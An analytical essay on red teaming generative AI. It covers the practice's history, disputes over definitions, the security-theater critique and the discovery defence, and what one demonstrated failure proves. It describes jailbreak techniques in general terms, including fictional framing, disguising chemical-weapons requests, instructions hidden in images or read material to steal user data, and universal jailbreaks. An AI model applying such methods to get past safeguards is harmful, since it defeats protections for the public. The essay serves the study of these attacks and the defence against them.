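# Red teaming as discovery and as assurance: what adversarial tests of AI systems can show

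## What red teaming is and what it is used for

Red teaming an artificial intelligence (AI) system means deliberately trying to make it fail or behave harmfully, so that the people responsible for it learn its weaknesses. The testers may work for the developer or come from outside. Today they mostly test generative AI, which includes systems such as chatbots and image generators that produce text, pictures or sound in response to a user's request, or prompt.

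Every major developer of generative AI claims to do some red teaming, according to *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the British communications regulator. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing, and *Recital 114* adds that evaluation should happen in particular before a model first goes on the market. Feffer and Sinha (2024) warn in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to security theater, measures that make people feel protected without protecting them much.

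### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red teaming comes from military exercises. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. In the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. Later the US Army taught officers to challenge their own side's assumptions, and the term came to cover that too. It was already loosely defined before AI developers adopted it. Cancian (2017), in *Red Team*, a review of Micah Zenko's book of the same name, points out that Zenko counts simulations, vulnerability probes and alternative analysis as red teaming, whereas the common definition covers only looking at a problem from an adversary's side.

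Computer security gave the term a more concrete sense. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency began having independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. The glossary entry *red team*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the team as a group authorised to emulate an adversary's attack on an organisation in order to improve its security by showing what a successful attack would do and which defences work.

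Red teaming changed when it was applied to language models, the AI systems that produce text. In August 2023 thousands of people at the hacker conference DEF CON attacked eight such models through the same text box any customer would use, trying for instance to get a wrong answer to a mathematics problem or a fake credit card number. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University noted soon afterwards that some experts found this closer to stress-testing software than to breaking into a network. The attackers were trying to get past the models' safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is an input, or series of inputs, that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

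Microsoft's AI red team, which dates from 2018, still looks for conventional security flaws, its original focus, but now looks for harmful content too. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. Majumdar and colleagues think the field as a whole has nonetheless lost something by narrowing red teaming from a method for questioning an entire project, from its first assumptions onward, to a search for flaws in a finished model.

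### The dispute over definitions

Participants from universities, government and industry at a December 2024 CSET workshop on AI testing generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods (CSET, 2025). A footnote in CSET's account of the workshop notes that some red teamers and researchers disagree, saying that the term now covers safety tests in which nobody plays an adversary. Microsoft's practice fits their description. Its testers have posed as users in distress to see how a chatbot responds, and have checked an image generator for gender bias by sending it prompts about secretaries and bosses, 50 times each.

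Official definitions do not settle what red teaming is. The 2023 US executive order on AI, as quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), defined it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, "most often" carried out by dedicated teams using adversarial methods. *What is Red Teaming?*, a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, extends the search to harmful capabilities. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for red teaming by the public, finds no coherent theory behind the practice. It infers from what testers do that their main goal is coverage, a complete view of the ways a system can do harm.

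Workshop participants also asked what it means to "break" a model. The example used from here on is a chatbot that must not give dangerous chemical instructions. A network intruder either gained access or did not, but a chatbot's answer about toxic gases might be a safety warning, a textbook summary or real help to a poisoner, so someone has to decide which answers count as breaking the model.

Three neighbouring activities add to the confusion:

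- A benchmark puts the same fixed list of prompts to every model and scores the replies, so that people can compare models. One that the group ML Commons released in April 2024 contains more than 43,000 prompts.
- Capability elicitation is testing to learn what a model can do. With the chatbot, an elicitor wants to know whether the model understands how to make a nerve agent, and a red teamer whether a user could get that knowledge out of it; CSET found that people often use the two terms interchangeably.
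- An audit checks a developer's systems, records or procedures against stated criteria and ends in a finding on whether they comply. Auditors may use a red-team exercise as one piece of evidence.

### One exercise from start to finish

Ofcom divides a red-teaming exercise into planning, attacking, analysing the results and acting on them. For the chatbot, planning starts with defining the harm. "Dangerous chemistry" is too vague, since the chatbot should still help a student balance an equation or tell a parent which cleaning products not to mix. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from the developer Anthropic, has a more usable rule, covering conversations about the chemicals in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It lists the forbidden topics, including acquiring the chemicals, producing them and combining them with a means of delivery.

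The planners also need a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill and time they have. A bored teenager with a free account and a trained chemist with three months to work call for different tests and different testers. To test GPT-4, OpenAI recruited outside experts in fields from chemistry to law. The Frontier Model Forum puts their number at 41. Ofcom puts it at 50 and reports that each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model, apparently for about $100 an hour. In another exercise, Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers $15 to $20 an hour and collected nearly 40,000 prompts over eight months. A crowd that large can produce varied prompts, but few crowdworkers could judge whether a chemical synthesis would work.

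Next the company decides which version of the system to hand over. Testing the model without safeguards shows what chemistry information the model can provide, while testing the finished product, filters included, shows how much of that information a customer could extract. Ahmad and colleagues point out that findings from an early version may be obsolete by release, while tests of the live product reflect its full protections but come after the public has it. CSET suggests that every test of safeguards include a version without them for comparison. In 2023, biosecurity experts probed a model for Anthropic for more than 150 hours. Anthropic taught them how to jailbreak the model and gave them an interface without the public product's monitoring.

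The tester then asks the chatbot outright for something it should refuse. If it refuses, the tester recasts the request as a scene in a novel, and if the chatbot refuses less firmly, the tester pushes that approach further. A complete attempt of this sort, in which each try builds on the last, is a campaign (Ahmad and colleagues use the word more broadly, for a whole testing effort). Software can do some of this work. Microsoft's open-source toolkit PyRIT, for example, generates variants of prompts, runs known attacks and scores the replies. Most jailbreaks work for only some requests, but a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works for most or all harmful requests in a domain. Universal jailbreaks matter more because making a chemical weapon takes many steps, and an attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new trick for each step.

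Someone or something must then decide which replies count as failures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this the judge. It may be a person, a program that searches for certain words, or another language model, and its verdict stands in, often imperfectly, for that of an ideal expert. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models can recognise hate speech well enough but are less reliable on specialised subjects such as chemical weapons, where Microsoft has had to bring in experts. The team uses the judge's verdicts to calculate an attack success rate, the share of attack goals counted as achieved.

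OpenAI's testers typically document each finding with the prompts and replies, the type of harm, a severity grade and the reasons for it. OpenAI publishes some of this in a system card, the technical document in which a developer reports a model's tests and known limits at release.

Repair is separate from red teaming, and at Microsoft the product teams do it. Engineers can retrain the model or add filters to its inputs and outputs, and the company can hold back the release. Testers of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E found a class of prompts that bypassed its barriers to sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those barriers before deployment. But experts told Ofcom that companies can find new safeguards hard to implement and sometimes skip this step because they are eager to launch. After a repair, the red team should attack again, since the fix may fail or introduce a new fault.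 Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of attack and repair.

### Discovery, measurement and assurance

Red teaming can serve three purposes. Discovery is testing meant to find failures that nobody knew of. Measurement is testing meant to estimate how often a defined failure occurs under defined conditions. Assurance is evidence and argument that justify confidence in a stated claim, for example that a risk is acceptably low.

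| Purpose | Question about the chatbot | Output | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Is there a way to get chemical-weapons help that we have not thought of? | A description of the failure, with the steps to reproduce it | Testers find something new that matters |
| Measurement | How often do attacks of a stated kind get such help from this version? | A rate, with its conditions and margin of error | The estimate is accurate, whether high or low |
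| Assurance | Do we have good reason to believe that releasing it adds little risk? | A claim, with the argument and evidence for it | Confidence in the claim matches the strength of the evidence |

OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, are a good example of discovery. Red teamers found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice, which nobody had intended. One reproducible demonstration is enough to show that a system can fail in a particular way, but measuring how often it fails requires further work. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that red teaming traditionally produced qualitative findings about weaknesses and ways to exploit them, and that people increasingly use it to produce numbers for comparing systems.

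Assurance requires more than either. A claim about risk depends on how many people will try an attack and whether the chemistry in the replies would work, and even an accurate attack success rate doesn't measure these. Developers can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Often there is no such argument, and the red-teaming exercise is used in its place. CSET gives the example of a company that announces it will red-team a model for safety. The company is describing a plan to look for problems, but listeners often take it as a promise that the model will be safe afterwards. Developers also have a commercial reason to use red teaming as assurance, since Ofcom names proving to customers that a model is safe as a key incentive for doing it.

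### How one purpose can spoil another

Suppose a tester sends the chatbot 100 prompts, spread evenly over the forbidden topics, and two get through, both disguised as questions about cleaning up an old laboratory. She uses that disguise for her next 100 prompts, and 60 get through. This is excellent discovery work, and Ofcom counts the freedom to pursue a weakness once it appears as one of red teaming's advantages. But her overall success rate of 31 per cent (62 of 200) is almost meaningless, because it depends on how she divided her prompts between the original spread, which succeeded 2 per cent of the time, and the disguise, which succeeded 60 per cent of the time. If she had stopped after 110 prompts, the rate would have been far lower, though the chatbot and its weakness would have been the same.

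A fixed set of prompts avoids this. The company can run the same 500 prompts against every new version, count the failures and see whether the count falls. But it will rarely learn anything that the people who wrote them had not already imagined. In one of Microsoft's operations, a model that accepts images and text usually refused to produce illegal content when testers typed the request, but often complied when they laid malicious instructions over an image. A list of typed prompts, however long, would have made that model look well defended.

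Developers try to get the benefits of both discovery and measurement by doing them in sequence. While Microsoft was building Bing Chat on top of GPT-4, more than 50 specialists attacked it in weekly rounds. According to the company's account in the Frontier Model Forum's paper, these rounds supplied examples from which other teams built larger test sets, but did not replace measurement at scale. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI similarly used GPT-4 to expand the red teamers' prompts into a larger collection. This sequence is sensible, but the resulting collection has the most prompts in the areas the testers happened to explore, and a falling failure rate on it may mean only that engineers have fixed the faults already found.

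Seeking assurance can also make discovery harder. A company that has set a launch date and drafted a reassuring announcement has reason to prefer a short exercise with a narrow scope. Cancian reports Zenko's rule that red teams do no good as cover for a decision already made. How a company pays its testers also matters. Snap, which owns the messaging service Snapchat, offered outside hackers a reward for each vulnerability they found in its AI features, and they got around its filters with creativity and persistence. Such rewards suit discovery well, but they give hackers little reason to write up the approaches that failed. Anyone who wants to draw confidence from a null result, a test that looked for a failure and found none, needs to know what the testers tried.

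## The security-theater charge and the reply that red teaming is for discovery

Outsiders often cannot find out what the testers tried. Feffer, Sinha and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University collected public accounts of six red-teaming exercises. The organisers of only three had published specific examples of the harmful behaviour they found. That secrecy is one reason the researchers raised the question of security theater.

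### The original charge

The six exercises tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and the various models at DEF CON. They had little in common beyond the name. Some organisers ran a single round of attacks, while others used each round to decide where to look in the next. Anthropic asked the experts who tested Claude 2 to look for risks to national security, but it was more common to ask testers for "harmful" behaviour of any kind. Crowdworkers spent 30 to 50 minutes on each task, whereas in two cases red teaming lasted six or seven months before release. DeepMind used language models to carry out the attacks.

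These choices affected what the testers found. Crowdworkers short of time kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to elicit, so harder subjects may have gone untested. Experts with more time chose different risks and explored them in more detail. Organisers often gave vague instructions, hoping that a varied group would test a wide range of risks, but Feffer and Sinha found that this did not always work.

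All six exercises found harmful or risky behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. That isn't damning by itself, because a company that has repaired a fault has less reason to hold the model back. But the companies often gave no details of their repairs, so it was difficult for outsiders to judge whether the repairs had dealt with the risks. Feffer and Sinha also see a conflict of interest. An internal team may never recommend blocking a release, and an outside team that would recommend it often has no power to enforce it.

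They then classified 104 research papers. Of these, 69 dealt only with what they call dissentive risks, whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Another 19 dealt only with risks that people agree about, such as leaks of private information. People wrote and judged the prompts by hand in 20 papers and had help from AI systems in 42. Some researchers assumed that an attacker could only type prompts, while others assumed that he could tamper with the training data. Some of this variety may come from the search, which included papers on jailbreaking as well as red teaming. The count of papers on dissentive risks is also debatable, because it treats bomb-making instructions as dissentive on the ground that some people would accept them in some contexts. Still, the six cases alone show that people use one name for very different tests.

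Developers' public responses to this research were mostly muted. In a rare exception, OpenAI changed ChatGPT after researchers showed they could make it reveal its training data. It did so only once they had published their paper, 90 days after they first told the company.

The paper, whose full title ends with the question "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?", criticizes only the treatment of red teaming "as a panacea for every possible risk", not the practice itself. Its introduction objects more sharply to red teaming as a catch-all answer that quiets regulators' concerns. Feffer and Sinha allow that companies may be using red teaming effectively in private. They also report that in all six cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

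They fear that red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", in which a company cites having done some red teaming as assurance but gives no details of what the testers found or the engineers fixed. They want every report to state at least what resources the exercise used, whether it met goals set beforehand, which fixes followed and what other tests the model went through.

### Later critics

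Four later works extend the criticism in different directions. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) conducted 26 interviews and observed three public red-teaming events on behalf of the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. They think testing by prompts is valuable but too narrow. Red teamers in older fields also examine the organisation around a machine, and researchers who studied the Three Mile Island and Challenger disasters examined the role of routine practices. A tester might show that a customer can extract chemical-weapons instructions from the chatbot, while nobody asks whether the launch schedule leaves time to repair the filter. Singh and colleagues also object that public events let people test a system a company has already built but give them no say in what it builds.

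Majumdar and colleagues report a concern closer to the original one. They write that red teaming may sometimes be more of a performance than a real reduction of risk, since the field has not agreed on its scope or criteria.

Another complaint, made in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), is that testers stop once harmful content appears. If the chatbot describes how to make a nerve agent, the tester records a success, but the exercise doesn't show whether a user could follow the description or how much it adds to what the user could have found elsewhere.

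Spelda and Stritecky (2025) make the most sweeping critique in *Security practices in AI development*. They begin by explaining why nobody can guarantee that a language model is safe. Developers align a model by training it to give the kind of answers people prefer, then have red teamers look for gaps in the alignment. People give incomplete and inconsistent feedback, and the model may draw the wrong lessons from it, so gaps are certain to remain, and testing cannot find them all. They compare the problem to testing ordinary software, where the number of possible paths through a program grows exponentially and testers can run only a sample. The testers have to make assumptions about errors they have not seen to infer from that sample how reliable the program is.

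Spelda and Stritecky then ask why people believe safety claims that the tools cannot support. They draw on the security scholar Didier Bigo, who studied how organisations use risk-management routines to gain the authority to declare things safe or dangerous. On this account, an AI company acknowledges a public worry and announces that red teaming and research are under way. The announcement improves the public image of AI safety without narrowing the gap between what the tools can do and what people want from them. Spelda and Stritecky believe that this image helped lead to the 2023 US executive order on AI, which in their view accepted alignment and red teaming as sufficient for safety. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

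The part about guarantees is convincing, but it shows only that red teaming cannot prove a model safe, which few red teamers would dispute. The part about public image is an interpretation. Spelda and Stritecky cite company announcements and the order itself, but no evidence of how officials came to write it. The word "sufficient" is also stronger than the passages Feffer and Sinha quote from the order, which direct agencies to develop guidelines for red-teaming tests as a way of assessing and managing safety.

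### The discovery defence

The main reply to all this is that the critics have mistaken what red teaming is for. This discovery defence can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. Red teaming finds failures that nobody knew of.
2. Such findings are valuable.
3. The critics fault red teaming for failing to certify that a system is safe.
4. The people who use red teaming do not offer it as certification.

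Therefore the charge of security theater misses its target.

Premises 1 and 2 are not enough to rebut the charge, because an exercise can find real faults and lead to repairs while giving the public far more confidence than it justifies. A defender also has to show that the critics are asking for something nobody promised. Premises 3 and 4 are meant to show this.

The argument is a reconstruction. Bullwinkel and colleagues of Microsoft's red team come closest to making it, but hold only parts of it. They cite Feffer and Sinha among the sceptics and try to answer some of the sceptics' concerns. They insist that red teaming differs from benchmarking because it can discover new kinds of harm. In one operation they tested whether a language model could run a scam by voice. They jailbroke it, gave it persuasion techniques and connected it to speech software so it could talk with a victim.

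Bullwinkel and colleagues also deny that engineers alone could ever guarantee safety. They cite a theoretical result that if a language model has some chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will draw it out. Developers can instead make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. This commits them to premises 1 and 2 and, as far as their own work goes, to premise 4. They don't claim that critics demand a certificate.

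However, one of their recommendations goes beyond discovery. They favour repeating attack and repair until a system withstands a wide range of attacks. A team that stops at that point treats the failure of its latest attacks as a sign that the system is robust, which is a modest form of assurance.

The essay *Red-teaming*, whose subtitle calls the practice "both imperfect & essential", defends it in similar terms. Its author, a red-teaming practitioner, concedes that testers have too little time, lack common standards and share too little of what they learn, but argues that even an imperfect exercise turns some "unknown unknowns" into "known unknowns". Developers can use these to decide where to add a filter, and governments can use them to decide where to tighten controls on raw materials. This supports premises 1 and 2. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*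 (2026) also supports premise 1, calling red-teaming methods "empirically effective at identifying vulnerabilities". Neither text addresses the complaint that companies use red teaming to reassure people.

Other sources describe the limit on what red teaming can show without using it to answer critics. CSET writes in its account of the 2024 workshop that red teaming "can prove that a weakness or vulnerability exists" but cannot guarantee that there is none. CSET largely agrees with Feffer and Sinha, even though a defender of red teaming might quote this line in reply to them. It too complains that people treat red teaming as a guarantee. CSET also describes red teaming as an attempt to measure security, which is a different purpose from discovery.

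The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the evidence by an international group of experts, also warns that failing to identify risks does not mean the risks are low, because bugs often escape detection, particularly when red teams have limited access or resources. The report does not reply to the theater charge, and its classification of methods fits poorly with the discovery defence. It lists bug bounties, which reward people for reporting faults, under risk identification, but puts red teaming under risk analysis and evaluation, where developers determine how large a risk is and whether they can accept it. It adds that red teaming often informs the analysis of remaining risk, or the safety case, that developers' safety frameworks commonly require after safeguards are in place.

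*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* attributes the aim of coverage to red teamers, and this aim causes a similar difficulty. Anyone who says that testers have covered most of the ways a system can do harm is making a claim about the faults they did not find as well as those they did.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) offers an alternative to the discovery defence. She accepts the critics' objections but denies that they make safety benchmarks nearly worthless. She argues that a clean result can support some claims about safety and not others, and that a developer can calculate which ones before running the test. If she is right, developers need not choose between treating a test as a certificate of safety and treating it only as discovery. They can present it as limited evidence of safety and say openly how limited it is.

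### Do the critics demand a certificate?

Premise 3 does not hold for Feffer and Sinha. They observe that each exercise covered only a limited set of vulnerabilities, and conclude that nobody should expect red teaming to guarantee safety from all angles. They describe the existing tests as necessary but perhaps insufficient. They also cite an earlier warning by Wood and Duggan that red teaming "is not an audit" and that people who interpret it as one may share less about possible weaknesses. Feffer and Sinha object to how other people treat red teaming, but they agree with its defenders about what it can prove.

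The best evidence for premise 3 in their paper is their question of whether red teaming alone is enough for assessing and managing the safety of AI. But they ask it in response to the executive order, which had given red teaming a role in that job. Asking whether red teaming can do the work the government assigned to it is different from demanding that it do that work.

Several of the later complaints are that red teaming leaves important things undiscovered, and have nothing to do with certificates. Singh and colleagues want red teamers to look at organisations and society as well as prompts. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* calls for examining what happens after the harmful reply. Feffer and Sinha's observation about hurried crowdworkers is a complaint of the same kind. The reply that red teaming is for discovery makes these complaints more pressing.

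Spelda and Stritecky come closest to fitting premise 3, because they measure red teaming against a guarantee of safety and find that it falls short. But they take this standard from what they believe companies promise and policymakers demand, and they doubt that anyone will ever have tools that can guarantee safety. They propose wider participation in testing and small models with specialised tasks, which developers could align and test more easily than a general chatbot.

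Premise 3 does describe a cruder criticism. Suppose someone jailbreaks a chatbot the day after its release and concludes that the months of red teaming were worthless. The discovery defence is a good reply to this, since testers who miss one serious fault may have found forty others. Kaur's introduction addresses a similar dismissal of safety benchmarks, but doesn't name anyone who makes it.

Premise 3 needs correcting if the argument is to answer the published critics. Most of those who raise the theater charge object that companies and officials treat red teaming as certification. With that correction, premise 4 changes from a supporting point to a flat denial of the charge, and the defence depends on whether premise 4 is true.

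Premise 4 is also vague about who "the people who use red teaming" are. They could be the testers, the managers who decide on a release, the executives who announce it or the officials who require the tests. If the testers make no promises but the executives do, the defence answers the charge against the testers but not the one against the executives.

### The objection that developers switch standards

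Some critics may suspect that developers benefit from being vague about what red teaming shows, because they can present it as assurance when selling a product and as only discovery when criticized. Suppose a company launches a chatbot and announces that customers can rely on it because 50 experts spent six months attacking it. A month later, a student gets it to explain how to make a nerve agent. A spokesman responds that red teaming is a way to find problems and was never a guarantee. He is right, but then the company claimed too much in its announcement, which has already won it customers.

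This concern has some basis. Kaur writes that developers use system cards and press releases to present test results as evidence that a model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI has commissioned outside red teaming for its major launches since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and Ahmad and colleagues list five later system cards that describe such work. But a company can report a test without claiming that it proves safety, so whether a particular developer has switched standards depends on exactly what it wrote.

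The philosopher Nicholas Shackel described the general form of this manoeuvre in a 2005 paper on postmodernist writers, *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*. He named it after the medieval motte-and-bailey castle. The bailey was an enclosed area where people wanted to live but which was hard to defend. During an attack they retreated to the motte, a mound with a cramped but strong tower. In an argument, the bailey is an ambitious claim the speaker wants others to accept, and the motte is a modest claim that is easy to defend. When critics attack the ambitious claim, the speaker defends the modest one, then returns to the ambitious claim once they have gone, as if he had defended it.

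For the chatbot, the bailey, or ambitious claim, is "experts have tested it, so you can rely on it", and the motte, or modest claim, is "testing finds some of the faults". This is a case of motte and bailey only if the same speaker makes both claims and lets a defence of the modest one pass for a defence of the ambitious one. If the company responded to the student's discovery by withdrawing its statement that customers could rely on the chatbot, it would be correcting a mistake.

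The ambitious claim can be hard to attribute to a company, because the company can imply it without stating it. An announcement that mentions "extensive red teaming" next to the word "safe" encourages readers to connect the two. The company can later say, accurately, that it never claimed the red teaming proved safety.

Even a proven switch would not affect premises 1 and 2. The faults that testers found are real regardless of what the company's marketing claimed. The objection counts against premise 4 and the company's honesty, but it is not a reason to stop red teaming.

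### One speaker or several?

Defenders can reply that different people make the two claims. Red teamers write that nobody can guarantee safety, and then marketing staff, officials and journalists turn their work into reassurance. CSET has observed that listeners hear a plan to run tests as a promise of safety, which is consistent with this reply. If the reply is correct, nobody has retreated from a claim, and the objection treats people with different views as one dishonest speaker.

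This reply is fair to independent researchers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, was written by experts who are not answerable for an AI company's advertising. The reply is weaker for a company, which publishes both its launch announcement and its response to critics under its own name. Its executives can approve or correct both, and it benefits from both, so the company may be inconsistent even if its red teamers are not.

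The most direct evidence for or against the charge of switching would be one company's statements about one exercise, from before and after someone publicised a failure. The charge would be supported if the company made a strong claim at launch, a modest one under criticism and another strong one at the next launch, without better evidence. The charge would be weakened if the launch announcement had stated the limits of the testing as prominently as the reassurance, or if the company had publicly corrected journalists who overstated the results.

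Records of the release decision would help too. If managers decided in advance which findings would stop a launch, and went ahead because the testers reported none of them, the company used red teaming as assurance, even if its researchers call it discovery. None of Feffer and Sinha's six exercises led a company to withhold a model, but that doesn't settle the question, since engineers may have fixed every serious fault.

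CSET gives no figures for how often people mistake a plan to test for a promise of safety. Researchers could study this by showing customers a launch announcement, asking them how easily they think someone could get dangerous instructions from the chatbot, and comparing the answers with what the testers found. If customers were overconfident even after reading a carefully worded announcement, some of the false confidence would come from misreading rather than from a company that switches standards. But a company that learned of the misreading and didn't correct it would find it harder to blame its audience.

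## What one demonstrated failure establishes

Premises 1 and 2 of the discovery defence depend on what testers find, not on what companies say about their red teaming. The smallest possible finding is a single failure. For example, a tester might get a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, and record how she did it. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red teaming as a type of "existence proof", and exempt it from their criticism of attack success rates because the testers are not trying to measure anything.

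### The logic of a counterexample

Suppose the company claims that no input within scope makes the chatbot give chemical-weapons instructions. Write S for the set of inputs in scope and H for the set of replies that contain such instructions. The claim is then:

*For every input x in S, the chatbot's reply to x is not in H.*

A single input from S whose reply is in H makes this false, and it stays false however many other requests the chatbot refused.

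Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a refusal on one try and harmful instructions on the next. For such a system, the claim has to be that every input in S has zero probability of producing a reply in H. One harmful reply still refutes that claim. It doesn't strictly refute a claim that the probability is below one in a million, but it makes that claim hard to believe if the tester needed only ten tries. Nor does it refute a statement that the safeguards make misuse "harder".

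A single demonstrated failure disproves even an absolute claim of safety only if other people can reproduce it, the input was in scope, and the reply was actually harmful and came from the system as released.

Reproducing a failure guards against ordinary mistakes, such as a badly copied prompt or a test of the wrong version. It can take many attempts when the system behaves partly at random. If a prompt brings a harmful reply once in 1,000 attempts, repeating it 3,000 times gives about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Two refusals in two attempts therefore don't show that the tester made up the result. Bullwinkel and colleagues contrast this difficulty with conventional security flaws, which people can usually reproduce and explain.

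The scope of a demonstrated failure depends on what the attacker can do. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) ran three attacks for the research nonprofit FAR.AI on V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. One attack required only typing a prompt, while the other two also required access to inputs that developers can set when building on the model. All three count against a claim about everyone who uses DeepSeek's service for developers, but only the first counts against a claim about people typing into an ordinary chat window.

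Deciding whether a reply is harmful is often harder than it looks. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" prompts from a published study of jailbreaks and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. They also mention a judge program that counted some replies as successful attacks even though the replies contained only technical markers.

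When a model answers a dangerous scientific request, testers also need to check whether the answer would work. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how the institute scores model-written laboratory instructions out of ten for feasibility. A score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. AISI then had some of the procedures tried in a real laboratory to check the scores. Its jailbreak tests count only whether the model complied, and AISI cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, because the information may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

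The last condition, that the failure occurs in the system as released, matters because a product includes more than its model. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attacks developed against a model alone may not work on the finished product. If a tester gets the nerve-agent recipe with the filters switched off, she has not yet refuted a claim about the product. A product can also have weaknesses that its model lacks. Outside researchers found a flaw in how replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot were transmitted, which let them reconstruct the encrypted text by observing the lengths of the pieces in which it was sent.

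### What remains unknown afterwards

If the nerve-agent reply meets all four conditions, the company knows that its claim was false, but little else. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a red team that has found a working prompt may not know how likely that prompt, or a similar one, is to work again. It also has little idea why the prompt worked, and therefore little idea which other prompts would work.

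A demonstrated failure sets only a minimum for severity, because the system may be capable of much worse replies than testers have seen. Severity also depends on where people use the system. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a language model used both as a creative-writing assistant and as a tool for summarising patient records. An invented detail that might improve a short story could endanger a patient if it appeared in a summary of their records.

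How likely the failure is in real use depends on who would cause it and how much effort that would take. Attackers tend to avoid effort. When researchers examined 100 webpages that had apparently slipped past a detector of fraudulent sites, they found tricks as crude as cropping an image or stretching a logo. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic methods often work as well as attacks that require heavy computation and full access to the model, and sometimes work better. A failure that takes one sentence to produce is therefore a better guide to what real users will meet than one that took a laboratory a month. Some failures need no attacker. If a parent asks the chatbot which cleaning products are safe to combine and gets a recipe for a toxic gas, the text may be identical to what a jailbreaker worked to get, but Bullwinkel and colleagues think such accidental cases are probably worse.

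A failure in one subject is also weak evidence about the others. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) put the time needed to jailbreak a model at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Someone who breaks the chatbot's rule against insults in ten minutes shouldn't infer that its chemistry rules could be broken as quickly.

If engineers respond to a failure by adding a filter and the tester's prompt stops working, the filter may have blocked just that wording and left the weakness in place. They can find out only by running a new round of attacks that includes variations on the original prompt.

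### Does red teaming find unknown failures?

According to Premise 1, red teaming finds failures that nobody knew of. Such a failure could be a kind of harm that nobody had considered, a new technique for causing a familiar harm, or a familiar technique that works on a system where nobody had tried it.

The voice scam that Microsoft's team built may be a new kind of harm. The team was looking for dangers that come with new abilities, in this case persuasion. Telephone fraud is old and the speech software was readily available, but the team demonstrated that a language model could run the whole conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues call the system a proof of concept and report no trial on real victims, so it establishes that someone could build such a system but not that it would fool anyone.

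Another of their cases involved a long-known type of security flaw in a new setting, an application that used generative AI to process videos. The application relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video files. An attacker could upload a specially made video and potentially reach parts of the company's internal network. The product's engineers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. An ordinary inventory of outdated software would probably have caught the same problem, so the case is weak evidence that red teaming finds what other methods miss.

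In one operation, the testers chained several weaknesses together. They used prompts in a less common language to learn the names of the application's internal functions. They then hid instructions in material the model would read, which caused it to write a program that called those functions. Running the program let them take private user data. Each type of weakness was already known, but testing any one of them alone would not have shown that the data could be stolen this way.

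Microsoft chose these cases from more than 80 operations, and Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say how many of the others turned up anything new. As evidence for premise 1, the case studies are themselves existence proofs, which show that red teaming can find unknown failures but not how often it does.

By December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025), the report drew on two years of testing. AISI says its jailbreaks reliably drew out answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

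Two of the tests, both targeting biological misuse and made six months apart on different systems, illustrate the difference between old and new techniques. An expert broke one system in ten minutes using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the other took more than seven hours, and the expert had to invent a new jailbreak. AISI does not name the two systems, so outsiders cannot verify the results. That is a reasonable tradeoff for keeping a working jailbreak private, but it means that the public record does not meet the reproducibility condition.

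By the time AISI attacked the later systems, nobody in the field can have been surprised that a universal jailbreak existed, and the new information was how long it took to find one. FAR.AI's more recent results support the same point on a larger scale. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that the group systematically combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques and found 448 distinct universal jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none in two other models. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding one cost roughly $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI stresses that the weaknesses are not exotic and that other developers already defend against them.

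| Finding | Already known | New |
|---|---|---|
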